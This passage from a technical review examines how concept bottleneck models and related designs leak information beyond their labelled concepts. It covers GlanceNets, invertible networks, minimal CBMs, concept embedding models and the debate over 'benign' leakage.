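The last row is harder to interpret. Its points with one of the two answers lie where the two concept classes overlap completely, so uncertainty about the concept helps predict the answer. Lockhart and colleagues count the rise from 52% to 95% as a success because the model can now use that uncertainty. Under the field's information-theoretic definitions, it is leakage, because the latent carries far more information about the answer than the concept label does. The share of "yes" votes is a continuous number again, and it varies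 with anything that makes a concept hard to see. If wings are harder to judge in a dark forest, black-winged birds there will get fewer "yes" votes, and a head trained on the votes can use them to detect forests. The method removes differences among confident predictions but keeps differences in uncertainty. This matters little to a user who reads 0.7 as "probably black wings", but a user who attributes the latent's whole effect to wing colour can still be wrong.

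### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Marconato and colleagues, who introduced GlanceNets, explain leakage differently. In their account, it arises when some property stays fixed during training and varies afterwards. For example, an encoder trained only on 4s and 5s has not learned how to represent other digits, so its two latents may take different values for 8s and 9s, and a head can use that difference to tell them apart.

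A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder (VAE) with two sets of latents. One set has concept labels and feeds a weighted-sum head. The other is only for rebuilding the image, which gives details that belong to no concept somewhere else to go. Training minimises

reconstruction loss + task loss + β × distance from the prior + γ × concept loss

The prior is a set of bell-shaped clusters, one for each class, and β sets how strongly training pulls each image's latents towards its own cluster. After training, the model rejects a new input if its latents lie too far from every cluster centre or if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. The researchers set the limits so that 95% of the training examples would pass.

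The first GlanceNets experiments measured how well the latents matched the true factors, using two sets of generated images and one of celebrity photographs. The share of training images with concept labels ranged from 1% to 100%. GlanceNets matched the factors better than an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar task accuracy in 14. The measure used checks whether a linear formula can recover each factor from few latents, so it detects mixing among known factors but misses anything outside them.

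The latents looked worse in the leakage tests. The researchers trained encoders on 4s and 5s, then measured how well a linear classifier could tell odd from even among the other digits, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The CBM leaked about 28%, a GlanceNet without the rejection step about 30%, and the full GlanceNet about 2%. In a second test, they kept the position of simple shapes nearly constant in training and made the answer depend on position. The CBM leaked 80%, the GlanceNet without rejection 98%, and the full GlanceNet almost nothing.

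Nearly all of the improvement comes from how the researchers scored rejections. The full model rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the researchers gave each rejected image a random answer. If the remaining 15% leaked at the old rate of 30%, the total would be 4.5%, close to the reported figure. The VAE latents alone leaked slightly more than the CBM's. This fits the later proof that aligned latents cannot leak, because training can only align latents on the kinds of input it covers.

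Refusing to answer on strange inputs stops a user from trusting an explanation that has no basis, but it does nothing about leakage on familiar inputs, where Parisini and colleagues measured it. The pull towards the clusters doesn't help there either, because it depends on the class and not on the concept label. It can reduce variation within a species while leaving the latents free to encode the species. Marconato and colleagues later described GlanceNets as the only CBM they knew of that explicitly optimises for alignment, but counted the moderate number of annotations it needs as a major drawback.

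### Sorting information without removing any

Esser and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and use an invertible network to translate the activations of one of its layers into concept factors and a residual. The translation loses no information, so the original model's accuracy cannot change.

Instead of labels on single images, training uses pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. The network learns to make the species factors of the pair similar and all the other factors unrelated. For a pair a and b that share concept F, the assumed relation is

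factor F of b = σ × factor F of a + noise with variance (1 − σ²)

where σ lies between 0 and 1, and every other factor of b is pure noise with a variance of 1. The closer σ is to 1, the less room the factor has for differences between animals of the same species. When real pairs are scarce, a user can draw two sketches that differ in, say, roundness, and a style-transfer program turns ordinary photographs into training pairs.

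The number of dimensions each factor gets depends on how strongly the activations of paired images correlate. For coloured digits, a network trained to rebuild the images had 12 of its 64 dimensions assigned to the digit and 19 to colour. A network trained to recognise digits had 22 assigned to the digit and 11 to colour. The rest, about half in each network, went to the residual.

To test the sorting, the researchers combined the species factor of one animal photograph with the residual of another and turned the result back into an image, which showed the first animal's species with the second animal's direction of gaze. They also varied one factor at a time in the digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate. Its answers changed with the digit factor but hardly at all with the colour factor. This directly tests what the classifier uses, without needing access to its training.

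However, the evidence is mostly visual, and the researchers did not measure what each factor carries beyond its concept. The network learns from a pair of images only that the two have something in common. If all the photographs of one species have the same background, the training gives the network no reason to keep the background out of the species factor. A related problem appeared when they edited faces using a network trained without concept pairs. In several examples, making a face more bearded also changed the person's apparent gender, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data.

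The residual has an advantage over a bottleneck for attribution, because a tool can assign it a share of the credit for a prediction. A large share shows that the named concepts explain little of that prediction. This signal is reliable only if the named factors carry no information beyond their labelled concepts.

### What each design does with the information, and how it fares in later tests

| Design | Removes | Moves elsewhere | Leaves in place |
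|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | Correlations between latents | Nothing reliably | All the information in the layer |
| Hard concepts, head trained on true labels | Shades of "yes" and "no" that a head could decode | Nothing | Patterned errors, and everything in the scores before rounding |
| Hard concepts with a side channel | The same | What the labels miss, into unlabelled yes-or-no latents | The same |
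| Averaged rounded predictions | Differences among confident predictions | Nothing | How doubtful each concept is |
| GlanceNets | Answers to unfamiliar inputs | Image details, into latents the head cannot read | Leakage on familiar inputs |
| Invertible networks | Nothing | What the concepts miss, into a residual | Whatever paired images share besides the concept |

Later work supports hard concepts most clearly, at least for what reaches the head. In Park's 2026 test, a hard model with shuffled labels fell to guessing, while a label-free model kept its accuracy. A comparison by Almudévar and colleagues adds an important qualification. They withheld some of the known factors from the concept labels and measured how much the latents reduced the uncertainty about those factors, beyond what the labels already revealed. The withheld factors in this table are relevant to the answer:

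| Data | Withheld information: ordinary CBM | Withheld information: autoregressive | Task accuracy: ordinary CBM | Task accuracy: autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm images | 28.1% | 28.2% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| Rendered scenes | 18.1% | 18.4% | 100.0% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.2% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.9% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 1.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% |

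By this measure, the autoregressive models' latents are no cleaner than those of an ordinary CBM. They also kept as much information about factors irrelevant to the answer. These models restrict information only after the latents, when they convert scores to yes or no, so little of it reached the head, as the large drops in accuracy show. Minimal CBMs, which directly penalise unlabelled information in the latents, removed all of the withheld information on the first two data sets at their strictest setting, with about the same task accuracy as the autoregressive models. The comparison does not include whitening, GlanceNets or invertible networks.

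The two halves of the table matter for different kinds of attribution. Attributing the answer to the yes-or-no values is fairly safe in an autoregressive model, because the head receives no other input. A saliency map usually traces the score before rounding, since a rounded value doesn't respond to small changes in the image. That score can still vary with the forest, so the map for "black wings" may highlight trees even though the head receives no information about them.

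## Training experiments that penalise unlabelled information

Autoregressive models pass yes-or-no values to the head but leave the scores behind those values as leaky as before. The *minimal concept bottleneck model* of Almudévar and colleagues penalises leakage in the scores during training. The penalty is on I(Z;X|C), the information that a latent Z carries about the photograph X once the label C is known, and is meant to make each latent minimal as well as accurate.

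### From unlabelled information to a squared distance

The encoder computes a mean for each latent from the photograph, and the latent is that mean plus random noise from a bell curve. As in an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), the network then predicts each label from its latent, and the head predicts the answer. The new part is a small network that works in the opposite direction: it receives only the label and predicts the latent. Training minimises

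task loss + λ × concept loss + γ × (distance of each latent from its prediction)

The distance comes from information theory. Write p(z|x) for the distribution of the latent on one photograph, and p(z|c) for its distribution over all photographs with the label c. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(p ‖ q) measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q, and it is zero only if they are equal. The unlabelled information is then

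I(Z;X|C) = average of D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|c) )

Computing p(z|c) exactly would require every possible photograph of a black-winged bird. The small network therefore supplies an approximation, q(z|c), and the average divergence becomes

average of D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c) ) = I(Z;X|C) + average of D( p(z|c) ‖ q(z|c) )

The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is never smaller than the unlabelled information. Driving it to zero would remove all of that information. If both distributions are bell curves with the same variance σ², the divergence reduces to a squared distance between the latent's mean m and the target t that the label implies:

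D = (m − t)² / 2σ²

The paper's main text fixes the targets for yes-or-no concepts at +3 and −3, while an appendix describes a small trained network. With a variance of 1, the penalty for a "yes" latent is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08 if its mean is 3.4, and 2² / 2 = 2 if its mean is 5.

The squared distance penalises every departure from the target, in either direction, whereas the usual concept loss pushes scores away from zero. If the latent is a raw score for "yes", the usual loss is 0.049 at a score of 3, 0.007 at 5 and 0.0003 at 8. It hardly distinguishes 5 from 8, so the encoder can use that whole range to store other information.

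Suppose the latent for black-winged birds has a mean of 3.4 in forests and 2.6 over water. Each mean incurs a penalty of 0.08 nats, which limits the unlabelled information to 0.12 bits. An observer could guess the background correctly 66% of the time from one noisy value. The information limit applies only to the noisy latent. The mean still separates forest from water perfectly, so the noise does not protect a saliency map that traces the mean.

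Fixed targets have two side effects. First, they can penalise a latent that carries no unlabelled information. If every black-winged bird had a mean of 3.4, the penalty would still be 0.08, whereas a trained target would move to 3.4 and remove it. Second, they produce intermediate means for unclear photographs. Minimising the squared distance to a fixed target is ordinary regression on the label, in which the best prediction is an average. If a blurred photograph leaves a 70% chance of black wings, the mean with the lowest expected penalty is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−3) = 1.2. A penalised latent can therefore still indicate how hard a concept is to see, much as the averaged votes of Lockhart and colleagues do.

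### What the penalty removed, and what it cost

In their comparison with autoregressive models, Almudévar and colleagues measured withheld information by the *uncertainty reduction ratio*. It is the share of the uncertainty about a withheld factor N, once the labels are known, that the latents remove:

ratio = 100% × I(N;Z|C) / H(N|C)

A ratio of 0% means the latents contain no information about N beyond what the labels contain, and 100% means the latents determine N. If N were one of ten equally likely colours, unrelated to the labels, a ratio of 28.1% would correspond to 0.93 bits of information about the colour.

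That ratio is for an ordinary CBM on the robot-arm images (MPI3D), and the strictest penalty reduced it to 0.0%. The ratio fell from 18.1% to 0.0% on the rendered scenes (Shapes3D), but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on the small real photographs of CIFAR-10. On the bird and animal photographs, there was little unlabelled information to remove even before the penalty.

Concept accuracy barely changed. This is unsurprising because the targets, +3 and −3, are six standard deviations apart, so a latent that hits its target produces the wrong answer in about one of 740 noisy draws.

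Task accuracy on the robot-arm images fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, close to the autoregressive model's 24.2%, so about 25% is probably the most the labels can support. The ordinary CBM's other 75 points came from information that its concept names do not cover, and an attribution tool would have credited those points to the named concepts. On the birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, two points below the autoregressive model, so the penalty may have removed some useful concept information too. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are acceptable, since most real concept sets are incomplete.

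The method fails on CIFAR-10, and this matters more than the two successes because CIFAR-10 is closest to ordinary use. The generated images show every factor clearly, so an encoder can match its targets on new images. In a tiny photograph, many concepts are hard to make out, and the latent for each unclear concept takes a value between the targets that varies with the picture. An encoder may also learn to match the targets on its training photographs but miss them on new ones. Raising γ would not fix either problem.

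### Does a ratio of zero mean that nothing is left?

Estimating the ratio requires predicting the withheld factors from the latents. If the prediction fails, the information may be absent, or the predictor may have been unable to extract it. The difference between the two can be large. In the rendered scenes, the ratio fell from 18.1% to 2.5% under the mildest penalty, yet task accuracy was still 100%.

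Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. The autoregressive model reached 29.7% on these scenes. If that is roughly the best the labels allow, they leave at least log₂(1/0.297) = 1.75 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and a model that is always right must get that information from somewhere other than the labels. For a factor with ten equally likely values, 2.5% of the information is 0.08 bits. The scenes vary in only six ways, so amounts this small would not add up to 1.75 bits.

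The missing information could be in combinations of factors, which a test of one factor at a time misses, or in very small offsets. The task loss rewards the encoder for keeping the forest distinguishable, so under a mild penalty, shrinking the offset gives a lower total loss than removing it. The head learns where the offset is because it trains alongside the encoder, whereas a predictor trained afterwards has to find it.

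The results at the strictest setting are more convincing because the estimated ratio is zero and task accuracy has also fallen to about the level achievable from the labels alone. The accuracy check works only for factors that affect the answer. For a factor that the task never uses, the estimated ratio is the only evidence, and the latents could still carry traces of that factor that would distort a saliency map.

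### Choosing the strength without knowing the factors

A designer who could list the unlabelled factors could usually label them, so in practice γ has to be set without the ratio, and the penalty itself is one guide. If the noise in each latent is independent, the sum of all the latents' distances is an upper limit on the information they jointly carry beyond the labels, including information in combinations that no pairwise test would find. The designer has to compute the sum on new photographs, since a small value on the training set may only reflect memorisation. The sum also has to be computed for the latents that the head receives, including their noise. If it is 0.1 and the head is still far more accurate than the labels allow, the head must be using something else, such as the means without noise.

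Surplus accuracy can also guide the choice of γ. One can raise γ until the model is no more accurate than a head trained on the true labels. On the rendered scenes, this test would have ruled out the mildest penalty. It cannot help with the usual bird labels, because they already determine the species.

Park's shuffled-label test needs neither a list of factors nor an incomplete concept set. The designer would repeat it for each value of γ, which takes one extra training run per value. Park also used the test on a new model that represents how concepts depend on each other, and found no sign of leakage.

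Leakage scores are less suitable for this purpose than they look. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), a study of image models whose latents come in one group per concept, decomposed the oracle impurity score. In five models, between 54% and 60% of the squared score came from how well each group predicted its own concept, which is unrelated to leakage. In one comparison, the score ranked two models in the wrong order, at 0.349 and 0.335. Tuning γ on this score could therefore reward a change in concept accuracy rather than a change in leakage.

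The concepts-task and interconcept scores miss any side channel, and Skirzyński and colleagues provide figures for models trained on automatically discovered concepts:

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

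The energy-based model, which bypasses its concepts, gets the cleanest scores. A penalty on the latents can have the same effect if the design includes a side channel. As the penalty strength γ increases, the latents lose unlabelled information and every score improves, but the head still receives the information it needs through the side channel.

### A penalty that does not condition on the label

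*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises I(Z;X) instead of the closely related I(Z;X|C). I(Z;X) includes the labelled information, so the penalty applies even to the one bit that a perfect black-wing latent should carry. Training offsets this by rewarding latents that match their labels and latents that predict the answer.

The second reward, for predicting the answer, can outweigh the penalty. Suppose that a latent picks up one unlabelled bit, whether the background is a forest, and that the answer is whether there is a forest. Keeping that bit adds a full bit to the reward, while the penalty, at its chosen weight of 0.5, subtracts only half a bit, so training favours keeping it. The method discourages unlabelled information that is useless for the task but allows task leakage, where the unlabelled information helps predict the answer.

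Penalising unlabelled information also doesn't reduce accuracy, at least on the bird data. The table shows results for the version that estimates the penalty directly. "Half withheld" means the researchers left out the half of the concepts that best predict the species.

| Model | Oracle score | With penalty | Oracle score, half withheld | With penalty | Species accuracy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
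| Soft, joint | 4.69 | 2.00 | 16.29 | 13.23 | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Hard, independent | 3.77 | 3.69 | 14.27 | 14.00 | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Autoregressive | 3.90 | 2.72 | 14.16 | 11.09 | 76.1% | 77.4% |

On the full concept set, the soft model's impurity fell by more than half. It fell by less than a fifth when the most useful concepts were missing, which is when leaking can improve a model's accuracy most. The hard model gained almost five points of accuracy, but any change in its impurity was within the noise, so something other than lower impurity probably explains the gain. Accuracy on the animal photographs changed little, and for some models it fell slightly. On aPY, a third set of photographs, the soft joint model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%.

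In some measurements during training, the ordinary CBMs carried less information about the photographs than the penalised ones did, the reverse of what the penalty should produce. The paper's explanation is that ordinary CBMs "over-compress" and lose useful features. If so, the penalised models improved because they kept more useful information, which is not evidence that penalising information works. The researchers also tried six penalty weights and settled on 0.5, but the search was inconclusive.

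### What happens when a user corrects a concept

Intervention on a minimal CBM has a clear definition, which Almudévar and colleagues present as a main benefit of the design. The small network that predicts latents from labels supplies the value for "yes", so nobody has to pick a percentile. With fixed targets, a user sets the latent to +3. If the latent was already close to +3, confirming a correct "yes" changes almost nothing, whereas in the three-coin example a confirmation halved the model's accuracy.

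*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* gives intervention curves, which plot task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, for the related penalty. It reports that accuracy with the penalty rose steadily as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts, while the accuracy of ordinary soft joint models dipped partway through. Adding the penalty raised the soft joint model's average accuracy over the whole series of corrections from 54.4% to 64.6% on the birds and from 84.8% to 92.2% on the animals. The bird figures, unlike the animal figures, conflict with the rest of the paper, because a curve that starts at 72.6% and only rises cannot average 64.6%. Either the curve dips or the intervention test used different models.

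Dips in task performance after partial correction matter because few users will correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) penalise these dips directly and leave the unlabelled information in the model. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then one more, and add any resulting rise in task loss to the training loss. The penalty can change the head and the unlabelled latents but not the concept predictions, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts.

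The experiments used 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the bird labels and trained models with extra unlabelled latents on each set. For some models, training also included the task loss measured with all 50 concepts corrected. With this extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the sampled orders of correction, the model still did worse at some point than with no correction. Adding the new penalty reduced this share to 51.4% and the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

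Half of the orders therefore still contained a harmful point, although the harm was usually tiny. This may be enough for a user who only wants corrections to help. But it doesn't show that attribution is correct, because a head can respond well to every correction while the credit for "black wings" still includes the forest's contribution.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, take up an extension close to one that Almudévar and colleagues had suggested: they give the missing information latents of its own. Their model describes the raw scores of the concepts and of about 20 unlabelled latents with one joint bell curve, including how strongly each pair varies together. It then converts all the scores to yes or no before they reach the head. When a user corrects a concept, the unlabelled scores move too. With one concept and one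 unlabelled latent, the rule is

new mean = old mean + (covariance / variance of the concept score) × (corrected score − predicted score)

If the covariance is 0.6, the variance is 1 and the correction moves the concept score from −1 to 2, the unlabelled score moves by 1.8. Marcou and colleagues tested the model on birds with 22 of 112 concepts and on animals with 9 of 85. It predicted the answer better than competing models on incomplete concept sets, and corrections still worked. An attribution tool can assign the unlabelled latents their own share of the credit, but this is impossible with a minimal CBM because it discards that information. However, the rule makes corrections harder to interpret, because if the answer changes after a user corrects "black wings", part of the change may have come through unlabelled latents.

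### The reverse operation: concept erasure

A minimal CBM keeps what the label describes and removes everything else. *Concept erasure* removes what the label describes and keeps everything else, for example so that a later classifier cannot use a person's gender. For a latent Z that should stand for a concept, and an erased representation W, the goals are

one-to-one latent: I(Z;C) as large as possible, I(Z;X|C) = 0

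erased representation: I(W;C) = 0, I(W;X|C) as large as possible

Rogers, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *What We Don't C*, use erasure to look for features that nobody has labelled yet. They train a *flow*, a network that smoothly moves points from a Gaussian distribution to the latents of an existing variational autoencoder. The flow also receives the known labels. Running it backwards maps each latent to a point in the Gaussian distribution, and that point does not need to contain the known features because the labels already provide them.

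On a toy set of four clusters, the points ended up with no measurable information about which cluster they came from. A simple linear formula could then recover each point's position relative to its cluster's centre, but it could do so only partly when the flow ran without labels. On coloured digits, Rogers and colleagues supplied the digit and the amounts of red and green but withheld blue. In a two-dimensional map of the result, the digit groups almost disappeared and a gradient of blue emerged. The researchers expected some trace of the digits to remain, since a property such as straightness is a clue that a digit is a 1.

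The two operations are complementary when factors are correlated. Suppose again that forests and black wings agree in 90% of photographs. A one-to-one wing latent carries 0.53 bits about the forest, because the wing label does. An erased representation must lose those 0.53 bits, because it can't contain any information about the wings. It can keep the other 0.47 bits by recording whether the photograph breaks the usual pairing. Together, the two representations fully determine whether the photograph shows a forest.

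A clean wing latent lets a user ask how much black wings contributed to a prediction, while an erased representation lets a user ask how well a model could do without any information about black wings. Espinosa Zarlenga still sees a shared aim, since erasure also tries to control one concept without damaging the other information a model needs for its task. Both are also hard to verify, because a map with no visible digit groups doesn't prove erasure and a ratio of 2.5% doesn't prove that a latent is clean.

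## Intervention tests and the case for keeping some unlabelled information

A model can lose most of its accuracy when unlabelled information is removed, as happened with the robot-arm images. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from such losses. Parisini and colleagues say that if designers can't add the missing concepts, they should conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concept sets are normally incomplete, so a ban on leakage would make these models impractical. On this view, a model may keep unlabelled information as long as that information stays separate from the labelled part. Both sides appeal to intervention tests, and much of the argument concerns one design, the concept embedding model.

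### Concept embedding models

The *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed it to be as accurate as an ordinary network even when the labels are incomplete. For each concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". A scoring function reads both vectors and predicts the probability p that the concept is present. The head then receives the mixture

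v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

On the bird photographs, each vector has 16 numbers, so the head receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of the 112 that an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) would supply.

A user corrects a concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which gives the head only v⁺ or v⁻. Each time the model processes an example during training, it has a 25% chance of replacing each concept's p with the true label, so the head learns to work with corrected values.

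The table compares task accuracy with that of a soft CBM, a CBM with extra unlabelled latents, and a network trained without concept labels. Every head is a weighted sum.

| Task | Soft CBM | CBM with unlabelled latents | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two concepts | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Two arrows | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Birds | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
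| Faces, six of eight attributes labelled | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

The first two rows show that CEMs leak. In the first row, the labels determine the answer, but no weighted sum can compute "exactly one". If each vector depended only on its own concept, the CEM would fail as the soft CBM does, so at least one vector must also depend on the other concept.

In the second task, two arrows point in random directions. Each label records which side of a fixed line one of the arrows points to, and the answer is whether the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees. For two arrows on the same side, it is less than 90 degrees three quarters of the time, so even the best head could reach only 75% accuracy from the true labels. At least 22 points of the CEM's accuracy therefore come from information that the labels lack.

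Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also scored how well each concept's vectors group examples by the concept's label. On the bird dataset, the CEM scored 86.1, the network without concept labels 82.1, and the soft CBM 80.8. They suggest that the network without concept labels scored this well because many bird attributes occur only in certain species. Vectors that contain the concept can score well even if they also contain the species.

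In the intervention tests, correcting concepts in random order raised the CEM's accuracy but barely changed that of the CBM with unlabelled latents. The CEM also tolerated a few wrong corrections, and its designers suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the task.

### What a successful correction can hide

Parisini and colleagues consider a CEM interpretable only if its vectors contain the same information as the labels. They trained CEMs on three synthetic data sets, with weak and strong concept supervision, and with and without interventions during training. The vectors for a yes-or-no concept should have formed two uniform groups, but at every setting they formed a finer pattern that varied with the answer. Models whose vectors carried more information about the answer had higher task accuracy. Concept accuracy was unrelated to both task accuracy and the amount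 of this information.

The CEM's designers had seen a similar pattern in the "white wings" vectors, which lay close together for birds of the same species. They took it as a sign that the model had learned a richer, hierarchical concept, whereas Parisini and colleagues take such patterns as evidence of leakage. Both descriptions fit, but if part of a vector's contribution to a prediction comes from information about species, a user who attributes all of it to white wings will be wrong.

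Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in an ordinary CBM, at least up to a point, but it didn't help in the CEMs. As supervision increased, their vectors carried more information about other concepts, even though the researchers had chosen data in which the labels share almost no information. Leakage in the probabilities p fell at the same time, so someone who checked only those probabilities would have concluded that the model was leaking less.

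These measurements do not show how large the task leakage is, because estimates for vectors cannot be compared with estimates for the labels. The evidence that some leakage exists at every setting is much stronger than the evidence about its size.

The three coins show why a successful intervention can't settle the matter. C1 is whether the wings are black, U is whether the background is forest, and the task is to report U. Suppose that the wing concept has the vectors

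v⁺ = (1, U)

v⁻ = (0, U)

The head can read U from the second number, so its predictions are always right. Correcting the wing concept changes only the first number, so accuracy stays at 100%. With the single number C1 + 0.2U, the same correction erased U and halved the accuracy. Yet in both models, forest detection is attributed entirely to the latent named "black wings". Parisini and colleagues found the same in trained CEMs, some of which lost no accuracy under full correction despite severe leakage.

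Practising interventions can also create another kind of leak, which the researchers call *alignment leakage*. During practice, the head receives the vector that matches the true label, so training can make that vector more informative about the answer than the other one. A correct intervention then improves the prediction partly by selecting the more informative vector. The researchers found this effect on the three-number data but not on the two image sets, and it was stronger with more practice and more concept supervision.

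A weighted-sum head doesn't make a CEM's attributions easier to read either. Its weights apply to individual components, such as the seventh number in the wing vector, and these have no names. A tool can add up the credit for all 16 components, but the total includes credit for any other information in the vector.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such models leak but disputes that this is always a defect. The argument starts from I(Y;X|C), the information about the answer Y that the input X contains and the labels C do not. In most real data sets this quantity is well above zero, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Automatic labelling does not close the gap, since models built on it still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A head that receives only the labelled information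 cannot recover the rest, so if users are unwilling to give up that accuracy, the model needs another way to pass the missing information to the head.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Divide each concept's latent into a part Lᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Let R be all the residuals together. The conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

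localization: I(Y; Lᵢ | Rᵢ and the other latents) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other labels)

Sufficiency here means that the residuals contain all the information about the answer that the labels omit. This differs from a latent being sufficient for its concept, which means that the latent contains all the information about its own label. Localization means that the part a user can overwrite contributes as much information about the answer as the label would.

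The vector (C1, U) meets both conditions when wings and forests are independent, because the residual U supplies the whole answer and neither the wing label nor the first number contributes anything. If forests and black wings agree in 90% of photographs, localization fails. The label now carries 0.53 bits about the forest, but the first number adds nothing once U is known. The two parts are still perfectly separate, so failing this condition can mean either that a model has mixed a concept with something else or that the residual repeats information the label would have given the head.

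To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a *full-intervention loss* to the usual task and concept losses:

average of − log P(correct answer | latents after all the concepts have been corrected)

Computing it takes one more pass through the head, and it made training a CEM about 10% slower. For a given encoder, the lowest value that a flexible enough head can reach is

H(Y | C and R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

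H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

The proof assumes that a fully corrected latent consists of exactly the label and a residual, so it can't establish localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where interventions write it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

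One experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, overwriting 22 of its neurons with concept labels during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and each of these neurons came to predict its concept. Their average AUC was 0.81, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but well short of the 0.94 that models with a concept loss reached on the same labels.

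The evidence on interventions is stronger. On a bird dataset with an incomplete concept set, CEMs trained with interventions stayed responsive to corrections. CEMs trained without them, joint CBMs that pass on raw scores, and a CBM with 500 unlabelled latents all became almost unresponsive. Adding the full-intervention loss made all three responsive again, so leakage does not necessarily make corrections useless.

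However, where the model stores the extra information matters. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts labelled, soft joint CBMs trained with the new loss were at first more accurate than independently trained ones, but lost accuracy as corrections began. A soft CBM has only one number per concept, so a correction overwrites the leaked information along with the concept. Separate latents avoid this, but the model can memorise training examples through them. To prevent this on a data set of scenes with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the unlabelled latents at random during training.

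### Do shared weights answer the worry?

Espinosa Zarlenga's main test is the comparison of top weights on the bird photographs, in which a model with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled latents shared 4.31 of its top five weights per species with an independently trained CBM. The first model used the full-intervention loss, and the second serves as the leak-free reference. Their accuracy was as follows:

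| | 500 unlabelled latents | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

By the usual measures, the leaky model predicts concepts about as well as the other model, ranks them in much the same way and identifies far more birds. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we should call the other model interpretable but not the leaky one.

The shared weights address the concern that the head might use the labelled concepts in a strange way, but they do not show how much of each prediction comes from those concepts. The two models differ by almost 26 points of accuracy, most of which must come through latents that nobody can name. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the independent CBM with every concept corrected, so its advantage does not depend on imprecise concept scores.

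A list of the largest weights can easily miss a contribution of this size. Suppose that five labelled latents each have a weight of 1, 500 unlabelled latents each have a weight of 0.1, and all vary independently with equal variance. The labelled latents contribute 5 × 1² = 5 units of variance to the species score, and the unlabelled ones contribute 500 × 0.1² = 5. Half of the variation therefore comes from latents that a list of the top five weights would leave out. Comparing weights is even less reliable when the latents have different scales. In this model, the concept scores run from 0 to 1 while the unlabelled latents have no fixed range, so a small weight may multiply a large number.

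The unlabelled latents might be able to provide nearly all of the model's accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained a network without concept labels on the same photographs, and it identified 71.4% of the birds. Parisini and colleagues warn about this possibility, noting that side channels can turn a concept-based model into a black box if the head relies on them too much. A more informative test would measure the unlabelled latents' total share of the credit, or the accuracy that remains after fixing them at their average values.

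Espinosa Zarlenga also argues, rightly, that a partial explanation is still useful, but confuses the model's prediction with the correct answer in claiming that, with an incomplete concept set, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. The head of a leak-free model receives only the labelled concepts, so those concepts account for its whole output, including its mistakes. They can't account for the true species. The user therefore chooses between a less accurate prediction that the concepts fully explain and a more accurate one that they explain only in part. The partial explanation is often worth having, provided the tool also reports how much it leaves out.

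### When the images change

A side channel that helps on familiar images can do harm on unfamiliar ones. In 2025 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added speckled noise to test images and then corrected the concepts. With every concept corrected, an ordinary soft CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its head received only the corrected values. A CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images even after full correction, because a user can only choose between v⁺ and v⁻, and the encoder has computed both from the noisy image. The researchers call this failure *leakage poisoning*.

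One proposed minimum standard for any concept-based model is that, after a user has corrected some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts' labels. An intervention test on ordinary images can't establish that a model meets this standard, since CEMs do well on such tests without meeting it.

Their own design, MixCEM, tries to use the extra information only when it is likely to be reliable. Each concept has two constant vectors, g⁺ and g⁻, which are the same for every image, and two residuals, r⁺ and r⁻, which the encoder computes from the image. The vector for "present" is

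v⁺ = g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺

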